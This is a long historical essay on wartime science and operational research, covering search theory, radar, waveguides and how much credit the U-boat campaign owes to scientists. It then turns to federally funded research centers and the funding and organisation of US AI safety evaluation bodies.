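An aircraft that flies at 120 knots and sees a strip 10 nautical miles wide sweeps *WvT* = 10 × 120 × 10 = 12,000 square nautical miles in 10 hours. If the search region has the same area, the chance of success is only 1 − *e*⁻¹, or 63 per cent, because the aircraft covers some places more than once and others not at all. Another 10 hours raise the chance to 86 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes a total of 30 hours.

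An aircraft that flew perfectly spaced parallel lines would be certain to find the submarine in the first 10 hours. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives a 79 per cent chance for parallel lines under a more realistic model of eyesight, in which the chance of noticing something falls gradually with distance. It recommends taking the random formula seriously even for orderly searches, since navigation errors, wind and target movement make the real pattern less orderly than planned.

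The formula also shows how to divide flying hours between areas. Suppose the submarine has a 70 per cent chance of being in one area and a 30 per cent chance of being in another of the same size, and there are enough hours to sweep one area twice. The planner should search only the likelier area until the chance that the submarine is there and still undetected has fallen from 70 per cent to 30, which takes ln(70/30) = 0.85 sweeps. The two areas are then equally promising, so the planner should split the remaining 1.15 sweeps evenly between them. The total chance of success is 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an equal split and 61 per cent for using all the hours in the likelier area. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) later extended the calculation to cases where the exponential formula does not hold.

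Koopman treated separate parts of the path as independent as long as they were "not too near", which is awkward because his last step divides the path into ever smaller pieces. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, pointed out that complete independence would require the aircraft to jump from place to place. He instead used a continuous random path along a line and found that the average time to detection grew with the square of the line's length, because a wandering searcher keeps going back over the same ground. In Koopman's formula it grows only in proportion to the length. But real patrols do not wander like that, and Koopman's formula is probably the better guide for an aircraft that covers the whole area in long straight legs.

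Koopman wrote up the theory in a confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, and published a reworked version in three journal articles in 1956 and 1957. Search-and-rescue services adopted the theory for finding lost ships and survivors. According to the Coast Guard's account, the standard planning method had been in use for about 50 years, and nobody could still identify who had turned Koopman's theory into that method or find their reasons for some of its assumptions.

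### Schwinger's waveguides

A radar's waveguide pipes needed joints, bends, windows and branches. Each one disturbed the fields near it in a complicated way and reflected part of the power. Maxwell's equations, known since the 1860s, determined these fields in principle, but solving them in full for each new shape was impractical. The engineers needed to know how much power a part would reflect and how it would behave alongside others.

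Julian Schwinger, a theorist who joined the Radiation Laboratory in 1943 at age 25, found a way to calculate the effect of an obstacle in a waveguide without describing the whole field. A waveguide of the right size lets only one pattern of waves travel along it. An obstacle creates other patterns too, but these fade quickly. In a waveguide 7.2 cm wide carrying 10-cm waves, the next pattern across the width shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its strength within 10 cm. Farther away, a single number, the susceptance *b*, completely describes the effect of a thin obstacle that absorbs no power. The obstacle reflects a fraction *b*²/(4 + *b*²) of the power.

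An obstacle with *b* = 1 therefore reflects a fifth of the power. A second obstacle with *b* = −1, half a wavelength further along the pipe (about 7 cm here), cancels the reflection. A designer could measure values of *b*, or look them up, and combine them using the ordinary algebra of electrical circuits. Schwinger arranged the equations for calculating *b* so that an error of 10 per cent in the guessed field near the obstacle produced an error of only about 1 per cent in *b*. Nathan Marcuvitz, who worked closely with him, later collected the results in the *Waveguide Handbook* (1951), another volume of the laboratory's series.

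Schwinger was famous for working at night and had more freedom than most of his colleagues to pursue a general method. But others, such as Marcuvitz, had to turn his equations into a form engineers could use.

In a 1980 lecture in memory of the Japanese physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had also worked on microwaves during the war, Schwinger said that the waveguide work had taught him to separate what an experiment can detect from the inner structure it cannot. He applied this first to the forces between nuclear particles, whose effects at low energies can be described almost entirely by two measurable numbers, and then to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Calculations in quantum electrodynamics kept giving infinite values for the electron's mass and charge. Physicists avoided this by using the measured values instead, a method called renormalisation.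 In 1948 Schwinger published a correction of about 0.116 per cent to the electron's magnetism, which agreed with experiment, and in 1965 he shared the Nobel Prize with Tomonaga and Richard Feynman.

Schwinger was looking back over more than thirty years, and people tend to see more order in their careers in hindsight. In the 1930s, other physicists had already proposed using the measured mass. The immediate stimulus was Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford's 1947 measurement on hydrogen atoms, which used microwave techniques that Lamb had learned at Columbia's wartime radar laboratory. Those techniques are a more direct link to the war than Schwinger's change of outlook.

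### Purcell, and the radar that water vapour spoiled

Edward Purcell led a group at the Radiation Laboratory that developed radar at shorter and shorter wavelengths. In December 1945, as the laboratory was closing, he made his best-known discovery with Henry Torrey and Robert Pound at Harvard. They put a block of paraffin wax in a strong magnet, passed radio waves through it, and detected the wax's hydrogen nuclei absorbing them. These nuclei behave like small magnets that can point with the field or against it, and they absorb radio waves whose frequency matches the energy needed to turn them over. In a field of 0.7 tesla, that is about 30 million cycles a second (42.6 million for each tesla). The absorption was tiny, and detecting it required the kind of sensitive receiver that radar had made familiar.

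Edward Purcell and his colleagues detected nuclear magnetic resonance in their spare time, while they were still writing chapters for the Radiation Laboratory's books. Nobody in the military had asked for the work, which is now the basis of MRI scanners and a standard tool in chemistry. Felix Bloch's group at Stanford found the effect independently at almost the same time, and Purcell and Bloch shared the Nobel Prize in 1952. The principle was older than the war, since Rabi's group at Columbia had observed the resonance in beams of molecules in 1938.

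Purcell's group had also helped to develop radar at a wavelength of 1.25 cm, which gave still narrower beams, but water molecules absorb waves strongly at about 1.35 cm. If humid air absorbs 7 per cent of the power in each kilometre, an echo from 30 km away travels 60 km in all and arrives with about 1 per cent of the power it would have in dry air (0.93⁶⁰). The sets performed badly in damp weather, which was a particular drawback in the Pacific.

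Van Vleck had calculated in 1942 that water vapour might absorb wavelengths near 1.25 cm, but he could not say exactly where the peak lay or how strong it would be. The laboratories committed themselves to 1.25 cm before anyone had made careful measurements. A few months of earlier basic research on how gases absorb microwaves could have led them to choose a slightly longer or shorter wavelength. After the war, physicists bought the surplus equipment cheaply and used it to study how molecules absorb microwaves, the same effect that had made it work poorly as radar.

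### Wiener's predictor

Good theory did not always help. In late 1940 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, set out to predict more accurately where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Existing predictors assumed that the aircraft would fly straight. Wiener treated its path as a random process and looked for the rule that would minimise the average squared error, given the aircraft's known past movements.

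The rule depends on how strongly past and future movements are related. Suppose an aircraft is now 100 metres to one side of its average course, and records show that such deviations have a correlation of 0.3 with those 20 seconds later. Wiener's method predicts a deviation of 30 metres. This is the best guess the past movements allow, but it reduces the typical error by less than 5 per cent (√(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954).

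Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used recorded flight paths to compare their method with a simpler one by Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and found no gain worth the extra complexity. Weaver's section thought the work was not practical enough, so it did not renew Wiener's contract. The theory was sound, however, and after Wiener published it as a book in 1949, engineers used it widely to remove noise from signals. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published much of the same mathematics in 1941, so the war was not necessary for its discovery.

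### Did the war use up science faster than it made it?

In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to the president, Vannevar Bush argued that the country had been living on its existing stock of basic knowledge while its scientists made weapons. He was asking for government money for basic research, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but the history of radar gives his claim a lot of support. Maxwell's equations were about 80 years old, and physicists had understood resonant cavities and the reflection of radio waves long before the war. DuBridge admitted that little of the Radiation Laboratory's work was true research.

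Weaver's panel made the same choice in mathematics, preferring quick, imperfect solutions that could reach the services in time. When it did propose a broad study of how to use the new B-29 bomber, the Army Air Forces wanted the flight tests but, by Weaver's account, were "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the theory meant to connect the results.

The argument is weaker for statistics and operational research. Peacetime factories had inspected goods for decades without producing anything as general as Wald's test, and nobody had much reason to develop a theory of search before navies had to find submarines over huge areas of sea. In both cases the war raised a new question and brought a good mathematician into contact with the people asking it. Finding the answers took little effort compared with building a radar. Wald found the essential idea in two days, although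 the full theory took a few more years.

A statistician writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics thinks many people who entered the field during the war would probably never have done so otherwise. George Box, for example, later a leading figure in the design of industrial experiments, became a statistician because the British Army needed one for its work on defence against chemical weapons.

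## How much of the result historians credit to the scientists

The scientists' contribution to the war is much harder to check than Wald's test, which anyone can verify with algebra, and most claims about it began with people who had taken part. Blackett published accounts of his own work in 1948, 1950 and 1953, and his 1962 collection reprints them with his 1947 essay on E. J. Williams. Waddington wrote the history of the section he had run. These writers were often careful. Morse and Kimball admitted that anyone could have solved their mess-kit problem, and the preface to the Air Ministry's history says that many results came from teamwork between scientists and staff officers.

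Later accounts give the scientists more credit. The subtitle of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War* (2013) credits the men in the book with defeating the U-boats and bringing science to warfare. In a *Washington Post* review of the book, Evan Thomas (2013) described a struggle between "hidebound military traditionalists" and "the clever civilians who saved them".

Some retellings have also exaggerated particular results. According to HistoryNet, painting Coastal Command's aircraft white cut the share of surfaced U-boats that escaped detection from more than two-thirds to as little as 10 per cent. Walton reports a far smaller improvement of 20 per cent, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. HistoryNet's figure is also hard to reconcile with the American estimate that tired lookouts and similar failings still halved aircraft's contacts in the Bay of Biscay in 1942,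 after the repainting.

### Outsiders or colleagues

William Thomas, a historian of science, thinks the story of clever outsiders misdescribes the relationship between the scientists and the military. His *The heuristics of war* (2007) argues that military planners already had technically sophisticated methods, and that the scientists became scholars of those methods rather than replacing them. A review in Reviews in History of his 2015 book, *Rational Action*, gives some of his evidence. Blackett held in 1941 that officers, not scientists, defined what counted as a more rational decision. Tizard told a parliamentary committee in February 1942 that scientists who worked with officers first discovered how much they had to learn. Some of the quarrels were between scientists, as in 1941, when the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt tried to confine operational research at the Air Ministry to technical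 advice on equipment and lost to Tizard, who thought it should mainly inform tactics.

Thomas also explains how the bolder story arose in *History of OR* (2015), an article for the profession's magazine, OR/MS Today. He writes that wartime work mostly meant gathering and sorting evidence, with little mathematical modelling. Its veterans wanted to take it into civilian life, and the vague label "scientific method" let people fold it into a larger story about science, radar and the atomic bomb. In 1945 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal thought it marked a new epoch in which people could plan human progress. In 1951 Ellis Johnson, who headed the US Army's Operations Research Office, suggested setting up a group at the White House. People with such ambitions had good reason to present the wartime work as new and decisive.

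In The Santiago Boys' interview *David Edgerton*, the historian says that armed forces and businesses had long assessed their own operations, and that serving officers took part in operational research. He argues that the scientists' more important contribution was new weapons, and that Bernal and Tizard played this down after the war. He still considers operational research unusual because scientists conducted the investigations. According to the RAF Historical Society's *Journal 41*, Blackett gave some support to this picture in a 1960 lecture, when he said that senior officers and scientists had been growing closer since the mid-1930s.

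The record mostly supports Thomas on how officers received the scientists. Dowding and Peirse asked for their sections, and Pile praised his. There were exceptions. According to HistoryNet, one base commander barely hid his annoyance when T. E. Easterfield of Coastal Command's section arrived. But a warm welcome is weak evidence of results, and Thomas's argument settles less about them than it may seem to.

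The services also came up with several of the ideas first. The 1939 paper on surfaced U-boats and Appleyard's 1918 study of convoy defence show that people inside the services could do the analysis. But Appleyard's study was neglected, which shows how little such work achieved without a senior reader. The scientists' distinctive contribution was probably to count cases systematically and take the results to someone who could act on them.

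### Rival causes of the U-boats' defeat

In March 1943, by Walton's count, U-boats sank 108 Allied ships and lost 14 of their own. In May the Germans withdrew from the main Atlantic battle, and from May to July the Allies sank about 100 U-boats. Several writers credit this victory mainly to a single cause, but they name different ones. The historian John Buckley writes that Coastal Command "effectively brought victory" by closing the mid-Atlantic air gap, the stretch of ocean that aircraft had been unable to reach. Baxter calls the Torpex depth charge a "war-winning" weapon. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that airborne radar "turned the tide".

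| Cause | When it arrived | Comparison that could isolate its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torpex and the 25-foot pistol | April to July 1942 | Attacks with and without them on boats equally submerged |
| 10-cm radar in aircraft | Early 1943 | Night sightings per hour by aircraft with and without it |
| Long-range aircraft in mid-Atlantic | 1943 | The same convoys on days with and without air cover |
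| More escorts, some in hunting groups | By spring 1943 | Convoys with different escorts facing packs of the same size |
| Reading German signals | On and off throughout | Losses in weeks when the Allies could and could not read them |
| Better training | Gradually | Crews with more and less practice in the same squadron |

The table omits operational research because such research worked mainly by making the listed items more effective. The causes also multiplied one another's effects, so their shares do not add up to 100 per cent. In an invented example, aircraft sink two U-boats in one month. In a later month they fly twice as many hours and sink three times as many U-boats per hour, so they sink 12. Without the extra hours they would have sunk six, and without the higher sinking rate, four. A historian of long-range aircraft can therefore credit the extra hours with six sinkings, and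 a historian of weapons and tactics can credit the higher rate with eight. Both are right, although their credits total 14 and there were only ten extra sinkings. Writers who call different causes decisive may not be contradicting one another.

Torpex and the shallow pistol made each attack more dangerous, but they had been in service for most of a year by May 1943, so they cannot alone explain a sudden change that spring.

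Waters (1978), in *Seamen, Scientists, Historians and Strategy*, argues that the convoy system won both wars at sea, but his evidence is much better for the first. Waters recounts elsewhere that sinkings fell steeply from the middle of 1917 while the number of U-boats at sea was rising, and that neither the number of warships nor new weapons explained the fall. By November 1917, 90 per cent of ocean-going ships sailed in convoy. In the second war, even the United States had fully adopted convoys by June 1942, so their introduction cannot explain a turn in the spring of 1943, and larger convoys came too late to explain it.

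The best direct evidence is for the effect of long-range aircraft. In late 1942, convoys in contact with U-boats lost about a third as many ships on days with air cover as on days without it, with much the same weapons and crews on both. But Dönitz deliberately placed his patrol lines beyond the reach of aircraft, so convoys without cover were also in the most dangerous water, which explains some of the difference.

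Codebreaking is the hardest cause to measure, partly because a convoy that the Admiralty steered around a U-boat pack left no attack to count. Walton says that the Allies could read most German Enigma messages except during most of 1942 and for short periods in 1943. The Germans were reading 80 per cent of messages in the Allied convoy code by July 1942. Allied convoy losses were disastrous in March 1943 even though the Allies could again read most German messages, so codebreaking was not enough by itself. However, one of the short gaps may explain part of that month's losses.

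Codebreaking could also make the scientists' methods look better than they were. If 10 U-boats are in 100,000 square miles of sea and aircraft search 300 square miles an hour, 1,000 hours of flying spread evenly over the area will produce 30 contacts. If decoded messages send every flight to a fifth of the area that holds half the boats, the same hours will produce 75 (300 × 1,000 × 5 ÷ 20,000). An analyst who did not know about the messages would calculate a sweep rate of 750 square miles an hour and conclude that the crews or their radar had become two and a half times as effective.

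Britain kept its reading of Enigma secret until the 1970s, so Blackett's published accounts and the Air Ministry's history could not discuss it. Walton mostly sets it aside too, though he calls its role "enormous". Sternhell and Thorndike's American volume leaves out training, describes intelligence only briefly and does not attempt to assign credit.

### Slessor's two opinions, and a forecast

In early 1943, before the battle in the Bay of Biscay, E. J. Williams, then working for the Admiralty, and an American analyst named Raushenbush each calculated that an offensive there would require 260 aircraft. Admiral Harold Stark put forward Raushenbush's plan. The Admiralty asked for 190 more heavy bombers, but Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, objected to moving them on the basis of "a theoretical calculation".

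Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, who had just taken over Coastal Command, also objected, although the aircraft would have gone to his command. Weapons and Warfare quotes his autobiography, which calls the proposal "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". He argued that nobody could reduce leadership, morale, courage and skill to a formula. Yet in a foreword to Waddington's history of the section, he praised "strategy by slide-rule" and gave Blackett, Williams, Larnder, Waddington and others "a great deal of the credit" for the victory in the Bay.

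It is not clear which opinion Slessor expressed first. Law's bibliography dates his autobiography, *The Central Blue*, to 1956. The Centre for Maritime Historical Studies lists Waddington's book as an official report written in 1946, but it did not appear until 1973. Weapons and Warfare assumes that Slessor wrote the book's foreword in 1946 and later forgot it. His remark in the foreword that people "perhaps still" did not recognise the victory would fit a later date at least as well.

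The two passages may also be about different things. Slessor used his section's advice on tactics daily, while the Admiralty's paper was a bid for aircraft, and he received it only the day before the Cabinet committee discussed it. He wrote that he had gone straight to the First Sea Lord to complain. Even in 1943 his objection to calculations was inconsistent, since he used plenty of them in his own paper to the committee and within weeks signed a telegram asking Washington for 72 aircraft for the same offensive. So neither passage is good evidence of how well the calculations worked.

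The battle itself is better evidence. The main offensive began on 13 April with 131 aircraft, half the planned number, and few American reinforcements arrived before October. Patrols in the Bay sank two U-boats in the last 25 days of April. On 27 April Dönitz ordered his boats to stay underwater at night and, if aircraft surprised them on the surface by day, to fight back with their guns. Aircraft then sank 26 boats in 97 days, while April's rate would have given about eight. That rate rests on only two sinkings, but the command used much the same aircraft and weapons in both periods, so the German order probably explains most of the increase.

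Both plans relied on surprising U-boats at night with 10-cm radar, and neither had predicted a battle in daylight. Towards the end of May, Slessor told the committee that events had vindicated the American plan's calculations. But the forecast had come true with half the aircraft and in a different way, so the result only weakly confirmed those calculations.

Radar still helped bring about the order. Between 26 and 29 April, aircraft with searchlights made seven night attacks in which the U-boat's receiver gave no warning. The aviation historian Alfred Price points out that only two of the dozen anti-submarine squadrons in the area had both searchlights and 10-cm radar, too few to sink more than a handful of boats. The attacks seem to have alarmed Dönitz more than they damaged his fleet.

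His staff had encouraged the boats with reports of one that had driven off an aircraft with its guns, and could cite similar recent successes. Coastal Command faced the same question from the other side. U-boat gunners hit about half the aircraft that attacked through their fire, and in July and August they shot down about 11 per cent. According to Walton, the operational research section showed that the exchange still strongly favoured the Allies, so the command kept attacking from low level rather than bombing from a safer height. This is probably the best case for operational research in the campaign, because the two commands faced the same choice and one of them had an organisation for counting the results. The Air Ministry says the German armed forces had no equivalent. Bernal believed that this contributed to their defeat, but he was an enthusiast for the method, and the two sides differed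 in many other ways.

### Did radar win the war?

Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII* repeats a saying among Radiation Laboratory staff that the atomic bomb may have ended the war but radar won it. Their director, DuBridge, was more restrained. He wrote in 1946 that radar had "contributed significantly to the Allied victory" and credited the equipment to the combined work of British, industrial and service laboratories as well as his own, though he added that every set was far ahead of anything the enemy had. The foreword to the MIT Radiation Laboratory's technical series traces radar back to two US Navy researchers, who noticed in 1922 that a passing steamer disturbed their radio signals, and to a 1925 method of measuring the upper atmosphere with short pulses.

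Some of the laboratory's largest efforts, including Project Cadillac and the automatic gun-aiming programme for aircraft, arrived too late or saw too little combat to have much effect on the war. The laboratory's 48 per cent share of American radar spending does not measure what its equipment achieved.

The case for 10-cm radar against U-boats is stronger, because sightings per hour in the Bay collapsed when the Germans could detect the older sets, then recovered as aircraft received sets the Germans could not detect. A gradual improvement in training would not produce that pattern. MIT does not deserve all the credit, since one of the new sets, the RAF's ASV Mark III, was British.

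MIT Lincoln Laboratory's claim that the Microwave Early Warning radar "effectively nullified" the V-1 flying bombs aimed at London is harder to accept. The Radiation Laboratory had built only five of the sets, all by hand. Fighters, the Radiation Laboratory's gun-laying radar, new fuses that exploded shells near their targets and the capture of the launching sites also reduced the threat.

### Who kept the count

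Operational research sections could measure their own effect because they had the records, which were secret, so hardly anyone else could check their results. Coastal Command's section, for example, both collected the evidence on attacks and calculated the success rates. The Air Ministry's history relied mainly on the sections' own accounts, and according to INFORMS's bibliography it is still the only history of the Fighter Command section. Academic historians such as Maurice Kirby, Erik Rau (who has written on both the British and the American groups) and William Thomas began publishing on the subject only in the 1990s and 2000s.

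The history of radar has a similar problem, because Guerlac wrote his account as an employee of the laboratory. According to The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development*, he had full access, but some inventors feared for their patents and blocked its publication after the war.

Some participants wanted a larger role for science before they had any results to report. The International Churchill Society describes a dining club of young scientists who published a paperback, *Science in War*, arguing that Britain was making too little use of them. Most then went into operational research. In The Santiago Boys' *Jon Agar*, the historian Jon Agar says that such campaigning combined real alarm about fascism with a desire for more resources for science. This does not make the scientists' figures wrong, but they probably looked harder for reasons to doubt a failure than a success.

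The services' own records are the obvious check, but they are poor. When Waters joined the Naval Staff's history project in 1946, he learned that staff in Liverpool had burned the U-boat tracking plots on the night of the victory celebrations. Commanders-in-chief did not have to keep war diaries, and the Admiralty forbade any criticism of policies or individuals. Waters also blames a scientific adviser, whom the journal's editor identifies as Cherwell, for making the shipping statistics worse. Churchill had ordered the Naval Staff to count a ship as convoyed only while it had an armed escort, and the adviser had the rule reversed. Waters was a passionate advocate of convoys and calls the adviser an "evil genius", so his account of the adviser's motives needs caution, but the problem he describes with the definition is real.

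The claims that hold up best are those that can be checked against evidence outside the section's own reports. Geometry shows that a depth charge set to explode at 100 feet could not sink a surfaced U-boat. German records show which U-boats failed to return, and that some of the section's estimates for the Bay were too high. The hours that No. 502 Squadron flew under planned maintenance could be counted directly, although the trial had no comparison squadron.

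Most claims about how much the scientists achieved overall remain unproven, including the one in Budiansky's subtitle. The evidence suggests that they made existing aircraft and weapons considerably more effective, sometimes by a factor of two or more, but it cannot show that the Allies would have lost the Atlantic without them. By May 1943 the Allies also had more escorts and longer-ranged aircraft and were reading most of the enemy's signals, and in the Bay of Biscay the Germans had just ordered their submarines to fight aircraft on the surface.

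## Laboratories that outlived the war, and proposals for one devoted to AI safety

Historians still dispute how much the wartime scientists achieved, but the American armed forces valued them enough to keep them after the war. Three of the wartime arrangements became permanent institutions that still exist.

### Three lines of descent

The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and within a few years the Air Force wanted a similar laboratory. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States had no radar network that could reliably warn of bombers carrying one. At the Air Force's request, MIT started Project Lincoln in 1951 to design such a network. Its first director was F. Wheeler Loomis, formerly the Radiation Laboratory's associate director. The project became MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which dates its founding to 1952 and credits the Radiation Laboratory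 with many of its first employees and much of its approach to managing projects.

Lincoln now spends more than the Radiation Laboratory ever did. The wartime laboratory's peak rate of spending, in 1945, was roughly $820 million a year in today's prices. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress, puts Lincoln's federally funded research spending at $1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. (The report mistakenly describes Lincoln as a wartime creation, confusing it with its predecessor.) MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025) lists nine technical divisions, whose subjects include missile defence, satellites and biotechnology. It lists one group for artificial intelligence, in the division that works on cyber security.

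Philip Morse's group had advised the US Navy on hunting submarines since 1942. After the war, the Navy kept some of the analysts under a contract with MIT and called them the Operations Evaluation Group. In 1962 it merged them with another study group to form the Center for Naval Analyses. The center still posts analysts to fleet headquarters, which makes it the closest surviving counterpart of Blackett's sections.

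RAND grew out of the Army Air Forces' civilian advisers. One of them was Edward Bowles, an MIT engineer who had been secretary of Alfred Loomis's microwave committee. In 1944 Bowles brought in engineers from the Douglas Aircraft Company to study the B-29 bomber, and they concluded that it would do better without most of its guns and armour, much as Smeed and Dyson had argued about British bombers. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep such people in peacetime, so he found $10 million for a contract with Douglas. Project RAND (short for "research and development") began in 1946. But Douglas was competing for the aircraft contracts on which RAND advised, and in 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation.

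| Wartime group | Successor | Sponsor | Spending, 2024 fiscal year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation Laboratory | Lincoln Laboratory | Defense Department | $1,361 million |
| Navy anti-submarine group | Center for Naval Analyses | Defense Department | $100 million |
| Army Air Forces' advisers | RAND's Project Air Force | Defense Department | $48 million |

RAND also runs three other centers, two for the Defense Department and one for Homeland Security, which together spent another $187 million.

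The government's classification of these centers still reflects Morse and Kimball's distinction between advising the people who build equipment and advising the people who use it. It lists Lincoln as a research and development laboratory, and the Center for Naval Analyses and RAND's centers as "study and analysis" centers. Advice costs far less than hardware, and the government's ten study and analysis centers together spent about $885 million, two-thirds of what Lincoln spent alone.

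### The FFRDC as a legal form

All of these are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, non-profits or companies run for the government under long-term agreements. As of February 2026 there were 41, sponsored by 12 agencies. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. In the 2024 fiscal year they did more than $31 billion of federally funded research, 17 per cent of the total, up from 5 per cent in 1953.

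The rules are in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies buy things. A government-wide rewrite, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), moves them to a subpart of their own, 35.4. Section 35.017 sets these main terms:

- Before creating a center, the agency must show that neither its own staff nor private firms can meet the need as effectively, and that it has enough expertise to judge the center's work.
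- One agency is responsible for the center. Several can share it if one acts as the primary sponsor.
- The agreement lasts at most five years. The sponsor can renew it after a review, for up to five more years each time.
- The center can see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor could not.
- The center must not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It must be objective, independent and free from conflicts of interest, and must disclose its affairs to the sponsor.

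The access and the restrictions depend on each other. An aircraft maker will not show its drawings to an adviser who may bid against it next year, which was the problem with putting RAND inside Douglas. But the ban on competing does not cover an FFRDC's parent organisation, so a university or company can run one and still bid for government research through its other units.

The form has two main strengths. Because the staff work for the contractor, federal limits on pay and hiring mostly do not apply. Long agreements also let a center keep specialists who know the sponsor's problems. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

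Blackett would have recognised the centers' access to records and their exclusion from command. He would probably have objected to the rule that a Defense Department sponsor must approve all of a center's work before it goes on contract, because he thought scientists should choose their own problems. A center can still get some of that freedom by reframing a sponsor's question. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter's team instead studied whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack on those bases, and concluded that most should stay in the United States. The Air Force changed its plans, but only after dozens of briefings.

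### Audits and complaints

Congress has worried about the cost of FFRDCs for decades. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1992 that an "inconsistent patchwork" of controls had contributed to the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. In 2004 Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has listed the Energy Department's contract management as high risk since the early 1990s, though it later narrowed the warning to the largest contracts and projects.

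The Energy Department responded by supervising its laboratories more closely, and was then criticized for interfering too much. In 2013 three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that officials were approving decisions that laboratory managers should make. Requiring such approval undermines the main reason for having a contractor run a laboratory.

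Competition for the contracts seems to help less than its supporters expect. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that each competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost every bidder $3 million to $5 million. It concluded that in most cases the new operators had not outperformed the old ones. When it replaced the operator of Los Alamos in 2018, the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous operator.

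Centers also tend to take on work beyond their original purpose. The most vocal critic of this is the Professional Services Council, which represents firms that want the work, but the Defense Business Board also found in 2016 that companies could supply most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could provide. Congress limits the staff time the Defense Department can buy from its centers each year. Officials told the GAO in 2018 that demand far exceeded the limit, so some work had to wait for later years.

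Dependence on the sponsor is harder to audit. The sponsor pays for the work, approves it, judges it and decides whether to renew the agreement. In 2019 the GAO found that all five of the Defense Department's study centers had proper conflict-of-interest policies, but one cannot tell from such policies whether analysts soften conclusions to please the sponsor. In 2022 the GAO reported that the Pentagon office overseeing the whole program did not receive yearly information on how well the centers performed. As with the wartime sections, few outsiders can check whether the advice was good.

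### How governments organise AI safety work

None of the 41 centers specialises in the safety of frontier AI models. In the United States, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does that work. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

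The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Only one FFRDC, a center for nuclear waste analysis, spends less, and Lincoln Laboratory spends that much in under three days. In April 2026 the government appointed a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

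The center has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress asked why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to protect the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

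An act of Congress would make the office harder to rename or redirect. In June, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI, whose models the office may assess, asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A developer has some reason to want a strong examiner, since approval from a weak one is worth little.

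Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times the American center's, though Britain has far fewer frontier developers. The institute shows that a government agency can reach this size without being set up as a contractor-run FFRDC.

The Energy Department's laboratories have the secure buildings, large computers and weapons experts needed to test for some dangerous capabilities. The department's nuclear weapons agency has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. But most AI work at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley uses AI to speed up scientific research. Universities get a smaller role through AI Forge, a programme announced in June 2026. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications,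 describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, directed jointly by CAISI and two agencies that fund research. One-year grants can produce useful papers, but they do not give researchers the long familiarity with a sponsor's problems that they could gain at an FFRDC.

### Proposals for something larger

Proposals for an FFRDC devoted to AI are few. The most developed is *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945. The Federation wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory within two years. The laboratory would develop ways of measuring what models can do, test them for security risks, and study how they work internally. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs,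 which makes Commerce a practical choice of sponsor.

The Federation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also proposed a much larger government center, "CAISI+", in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. CAISI+ would stay inside Commerce and have its own secure computers and special powers to hire and pay staff.

| Body | Form | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI in 2026 | Government office | $10 million |
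| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | about $80 million |
| National AI Laboratory, prototype | FFRDC | a few tens of millions |
| National AI Laboratory, full size | FFRDC | about $130 million, judging by a comparable center |
| CAISI+ | Government office | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

Other proposals would not create a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the Defense Department to name existing FFRDCs as outside assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier models. The proposal concerns Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified tests of AI models and for "trusted partners" of the government. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that develops technology to verify how people use AI hardware and data centers.

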